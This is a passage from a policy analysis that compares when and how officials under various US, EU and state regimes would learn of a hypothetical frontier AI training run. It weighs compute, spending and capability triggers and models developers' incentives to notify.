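Officials can use a power to question or suspend a training run only if they hear of the run in time. The AI regimes can be compared on this point by moving the hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2027, when all three state laws will be in force. The developer is an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue. It decides the size of the run on January 20, trains from March 1 to May 26, and starts using the model for its own research on June 15. In August it calls CAISI to arrange tests. It gives the model to trusted partners on September 15 and releases it in October, in Europe as well as the United States.

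The table treats two abandoned measures, the American reporting rule of 2024 and California's SB 1047, as if they had become law.

| Regime | When officials learn of the run | What they learn | What they can then do | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance with a 30-day review (proposal) | January 30 | The plan, the security and forecasts from smaller models | Refuse permission | The run is unlawful |
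| EU AI Act | February 3 | Estimated compute and how the developer calculated it | Ask questions, perhaps demand safety measures, restrict sales later | Up to about $300 million (3% of turnover) |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | February 28 | A safety protocol, possibly without the run's size or dates | Demand the full protocol | Large fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | About March 1, if the risk assessment goes to officials | The company's own assessment | Block the run | Not specified |
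| American rule proposed in 2024 | April 15 | That a run is under way, then answers to detailed questions | Ask more questions | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| Testing agreements with CAISI or Britain's AISI | August | That a model is nearly ready for testing | Test it and advise the company | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | August 16 at the earliest | The model's cyber abilities | Designate the model and help choose partners | None |
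| California's SB 53 | By mid-September | Risks from the company's own use of the model | Penalise missing or false reports | None for the run itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | After June 15, exact date unclear | Risks from the company's own use of the model | Penalise violations, and check audits from 2028 | None for the run itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | October | What the public learns | Call the company's registered contacts | None for the run; $1,000 a day for not registering |
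| White House Accord | October | What the public learns | Nothing under the accord | None |
| Existing powers, such as FTC inquiries | Whenever officials ask | Whatever they ask about | Ask more | None until officials ask |

This comparison leaves out Anthropic's draft bill, the House bills and the Sanders–Casar ban because none of them clearly sets a date for telling the government about a training run.

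### The widest gaps

European officials would hear of this American run 194 days before the National Security Agency could begin testing the model. They would know little more than the run's size, but they could start asking questions. The American agencies best placed to warn the company about foreign spies would first hear in August, at least two months after the finished model could have been stolen. Under current rules and agreements, no authority both hears of the run before it starts and has a clear power to stop it.

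The date for the abandoned American rule is surprisingly late because companies would have reported every quarter, and this developer made its decision five days after the January deadline. If it had decided a week earlier, it would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security on January 15, well ahead of the European deadline. As it is, if the Bureau sent its questions on April 30, the answers would be due on May 30, four days after pre-training ended. A deadline counted from the decision, like the European one, avoids this problem.

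If the company instead keeps the model for research and never sells it, the October dates no longer apply, and the August ones probably don't either. The company could argue that the European duty never applied. Of the laws now in force, only California's and Illinois's would clearly still produce some information, through the summaries they require of risks from internal use.

### What compute misses

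Most of the early dates in the table depend on a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds by pointing to scaling laws, the regular relationships between pre-training compute and a model's error in predicting text. Models with smaller errors are usually more capable. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler think she overlooks what the thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute only to pick out models for a closer look, then test those models before deciding on safeguards.

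Even that modest role has become harder for compute thresholds to fill. The scaling laws behind them describe pre-training, but developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, where a FLOP may not bring the same improvement. Counting both gives a more complete total, but one that is less closely related to ability. Distillation weakens the relationship further, since a small model can inherit abilities from a parent model whose compute the European rules don't count.

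Algorithms also improve. If these improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, training a model as capable as the hypothetical one would take only 0.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later, and the American rule would no longer require its developer to notify anyone.

The research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. Ranking the two runs by compute would therefore probably have put the less capable model first. A threshold only separates runs above a set amount of compute from those below it, so the result depends on where it is set. With invented figures of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 0.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-5, the American threshold would cover only GPT-4.5, while the European threshold would cover both.

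A threshold far below the frontier can therefore still cover frontier runs when their compute occasionally drops. Growth in training compute tends to leave a fixed threshold far below the frontier without any action by legislators. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest runs had grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run in one year would be a quarter of the largest run the next year and a sixteenth the year after. However, officials would also be notified about more and more ordinary models.

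Heim and Koessler see reason to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if evidence shows that models of a certain size are harmless or if cheaper computing lets more small companies cross it. An agency would have to weigh these factors against each other every year or so, which is difficult if the threshold is written into a statute.

### Other possible triggers

A spending trigger adjusts automatically to one of these changes. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a $100 million threshold covers runs above about 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if prices halved it would cover runs above 1.6 × 10²⁶. As prices fell, the duty to notify would stay on companies that can easily afford to comply, but a growing number of capable models would be exempt. Spending is also harder to check than compute. A company that owns its chips has no rental bill, and a large customer may get a discount that outsiders don't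 know about.

SB 1047 combined spending and compute thresholds. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, its final version also covered modified models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At $1.80 per chip-hour, that much compute costs $37.5 million, so the spending threshold for modified models would have made no difference until prices fell by almost three-quarters.

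A developer's size is easier to establish than the size of a training run. A law could require every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to report all its significant runs. Such a company couldn't avoid reporting by distilling a model or shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But the law would need a separate test for which runs are significant, or officials would receive notices of thousands of small experiments. It would also miss a startup that has just raised enough money for its first frontier run.

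A trigger based on expected capability would come closest to what governments care about. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, so regulators would need a way to recognise such a model in advance. The developer would have to forecast the model's abilities, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duty to notify could make a low forecast without obviously lying.

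According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a metric for pacing the frontier. This metric might make forecasts less subjective. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The scaling laws concern this kind of error, so a developer could forecast perplexity before training. However, base models haven't yet undergone reinforcement learning, so their perplexity, like pre-training compute, doesn't capture its effects. The result also depends on which text the developer tests the model on and how it divides that text into tokens.

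Internal deployment is a better trigger for models that a company never sells. At that point the developer has test results, and reinforcement learning may be well advanced. But in the hypothetical run, internal deployment would happen on June 15, 106 days after training began, which is too late for a warning about theft during training. Lawmakers would also have to define the term carefully, because engineers try out a model before anyone formally decides to use it.

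These triggers fail in different cases, which is a reason to use two. A compute estimate could trigger a first notice in January, and the start of internal use could trigger a second in June. Amodei's outline uses roughly the same two points for its risk assessments.

### When a developer gives notice

A developer that cares only about money will notify the government if:

Benefit + (chance of discovery × penalty) > expected cost of delay + expected cost of leaks

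The benefit might include warnings about hackers and a quicker review later. Delay leaves chips idle, loses sales and lets rivals gain ground. Amodei considers the ground lost in even six weeks substantial, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Suppose three companies plan identical runs. Giving notice would bring each company $20 million in benefits and $5 million in expected costs from leaks. A six-week delay would cost $840 million, or $20 million a day. The companies differ only in how likely officials are to ask for that delay. The chance is 1% for the careful company, which has good security, 5% for the ordinary company, and 20% for the troubled company, whose early results are worrying. Under the formal regime, a company that stays silent has a 30% chance of being caught and paying a $300 million penalty, so its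 expected penalty is $90 million. The informal regime has no penalty for silence.

| | Careful | Ordinary | Troubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of delay | $8.4 million | $42 million | $168 million |
| Net gain from notice, informal regime | $6.6 million | –$27 million | –$153 million |
| Net gain from notice, formal regime | $96.6 million | $63 million | –$63 million |

Only the careful company gives notice voluntarily. Under the formal rule, the ordinary company also gives notice, but the troubled one still does not. It would give notice only if its chance of getting caught exceeded 51%, or if the fine were much larger.

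Under the informal regime, officials don't hear from the troubled company, which matters most. If the three runs have a 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the troubled company accounts for 77% of the total expected harm and the careful one for about 4%. Officials would have only the careful company's reassuring notice, which covers that 4%. Amodei makes a similar point about self-regulation, arguing that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI.

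These numbers are invented, and the results change with them. An informal regime may also have a hidden penalty. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that the voluntary review may become an unofficial requirement for companies that work with federal agencies. If the ordinary company thought that not giving notice carried a 10% chance of losing $300 million in government business, its expected loss would be $30 million, and it would give notice after all. The same threat would make little difference to the troubled company, and none to a company without government contracts.

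The chance of discovery depends on who else knows. Cloud providers and investors may know a lot, and some are willing to talk. Masnick notes on the technology blog Techdirt that Amazon tipped off the government about Fable 5's jailbreak although it was one of Anthropic's biggest investors. A company that owns its chips and has few outside investors would be harder to catch.

Giving officials more power over runs can also reduce the number of notices. If officials could only try to persuade a company to delay a run, not legally require it, the troubled company's chance of a delay might fall from 20% to 5%. It would then face the same choice as the ordinary company and would comply with the formal rule. Under a clearance law, the troubled company would be more reluctant to give notice, so the law would need a larger penalty or better detection to make it comply.

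### Thin answers and telling silences

Some opponents of formal notification argue that companies will disclose less once disclosure is compulsory. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises the worse possibility that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously at all. This could have happened under the 2023 executive order, because a company that had run no tests may have had nothing to report.

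But this affects some kinds of information much more than others. A company can avoid finding out whether its model can design a virus, but it will always know when it plans to start training. The evidence that mandatory disclosure crowds out voluntary disclosure is also mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's separate document for California's law, which supports the claim that legal filings reveal little. But Anthropic kept its own policy after the law took effect, so the public had both. Voluntary disclosure can also reveal little, as the limits on embedded evaluators' access show.

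Another argument for leaving notice voluntary comes from economics. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, people can infer bad news from silence. Officials might know that the three companies above are each training a model, but not which is which. If no company discloses its risk, officials will assume the average for each, about 0.87%. The careful company will want to prove that its risk is only 0.1%. Once it has, the average for the other two rises to 1.25%, so the ordinary company discloses its 0.5%. Officials can then infer that the company still silent is the troubled one, with a risk of 2%.

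This requires officials to know that there is something to disclose. It works quite well for OpenAI or Anthropic, because they always seem to be working on another model and CAISI would notice if one of them stopped calling. It works badly for a little-known company. If 20 companies have enough chips for a frontier run and two of them are secretly doing one, an official who hears nothing from a given company can infer only a 10% chance that it is doing a run. The argument also requires that companies can prove what they claim and that disclosure does them little harm, and neither is true of a confidential plan. Mergers are a discouraging precedent, since investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped after 2001.

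A regulator can learn more from a company's silence if companies with nothing to report must also reply. If every owner of a large cluster had to confirm each quarter that no run above the threshold was planned or under way on it, the regulator would notice a missing reply, and a false one would be an offence. The rule proposed in 2024 required such confirmations only from companies that had already notified the Bureau.

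### What to report, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, divide the information that developers could report into three groups. The first covers development and deployment, including upcoming training runs, and would go only to governments because it could help competitors. The second covers risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses. The third covers safeguards. Independent experts would also receive the second and third groups, as would other developers that contribute information themselves.

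They would also divide information among government agencies. A cybersecurity agency might receive information about hacking, while a biosecurity agency might receive information about pathogens. In the hypothetical case, one agency could learn in January where the chips were, and another could ask which biological data the developer planned to use.

For an upcoming run, Kolt and colleagues suggest a long list of disclosures, including the model's architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. Their appendix on cybersecurity adds data centre locations and known software vulnerabilities. This seems too much for a first notice. In January, an official booking testers for June does not need the exact rewards the developer will use in reinforcement learning, which may be among its most valuable secrets. A single file containing both the data centre's address and the weaknesses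 in its software would be very useful to a thief.

Some of the security information is available elsewhere, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains, so an agency that needed those details would have to ask for them.

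Anonymity would not protect developers much. Kolt and colleagues propose removing names from some of the reports that other companies see, but concede that readers may be able to guess the source. Anyone in the industry probably could, since perhaps 15 developers in the world are above the threshold. Reason Foundation mentions that California will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports from 2027, and these may have the same problem.

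### Whether agencies can use a notice

Kolt and colleagues want the recipient to have secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. No American agency clearly has all four. CAISI has tested dozens of models but can't compel anyone to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security has legal powers, but its head pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had analysed Fable 5. The National Security Agency is good at keeping secrets and at cyber operations, but it doesn't specialise in biology, and the public would find it hard to judge its work.

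Receiving notices would take few people. If two officials spent two weeks on each of 15 notices a year, they would need about 2,400 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Acting on the notices would take many more people, because testing one model can occupy a team for weeks. An understaffed agency might therefore ignore its notices. But early notice is most useful to such an agency, because it can't start testing quickly. From February 3, it would have 112 days to borrow specialists or hire contractors before pre-training ended.

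Finding specialists may be harder than paying them. Such an agency would want people like those who wrote and advised on the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Since working on it, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators start with limited expertise and access to information. It recommends that governments begin mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, urgently build up staff and write more specific rules later. A duty to notify is one of the few requirements that a government following this plan could write as a specific rule from the beginning, because officials don't need to know which safety methods work. The notices would also give them some of the information they lack. However, specific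 rules can go out of date, and a compute threshold is especially likely to.

Keeping the notices short helps protect them. A spy would gain something from learning that a company planned to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP from March 1, but much less than from a description of its training methods. The agency could keep the file on computers without an internet connection and delete the location of the chips after release. Officials may also misuse what they receive, which is a reason to record who reads each notice.

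### Mixed designs

A government could make a few facts compulsory and leave the rest to conversation. The compulsory notice might contain:

- the company's name and a contact who can answer questions at any hour
- the estimated compute, with pre-training and planned reinforcement learning listed separately
- the planned start and end dates
- the owner and location of the chips
- the expected date of first internal use.

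The hypothetical developer would know all of this, at least roughly, by the end of January. It could file the notice on January 30, start on March 1 whether or not anyone replied, and send a correction if a date moved by more than two weeks or the compute by more than 30%. Listing reinforcement learning separately would let officials see when its share of training compute was changing, as it apparently did with GPT-5.

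The voluntary part could cover forecasts, early test results and security. To encourage candour, Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting. Congress would have to draft this protection narrowly, so that it covered only the report and victims could still prove a defect from other evidence. If it also covered the underlying facts, a company could mention every known defect to CAISI and then argue that victims couldn't sue over any of them.

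Kolt and colleagues propose that each company joining a purely voluntary scheme pay a bond in advance and get it back gradually if it takes part in good faith. With a 30% chance of getting caught, the ordinary company in the example would give notice once its bond exceeded $90 million. The troubled company would need a bond of more than $510 million and would probably decline to join.

Under the European system, officials must rely on conversation to learn the dates and the location of the chips, although a company could state both in one line. A mixed design can also fail in the opposite way. If officials treat every refusal to talk as suspicious, the voluntary half becomes compulsory in practice. Congress could bar the agency from penalising a company merely for declining to talk. The troubled company might then file its notice and refuse to discuss it, but officials would still know which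 company to investigate and roughly how long they had before the model was finished.
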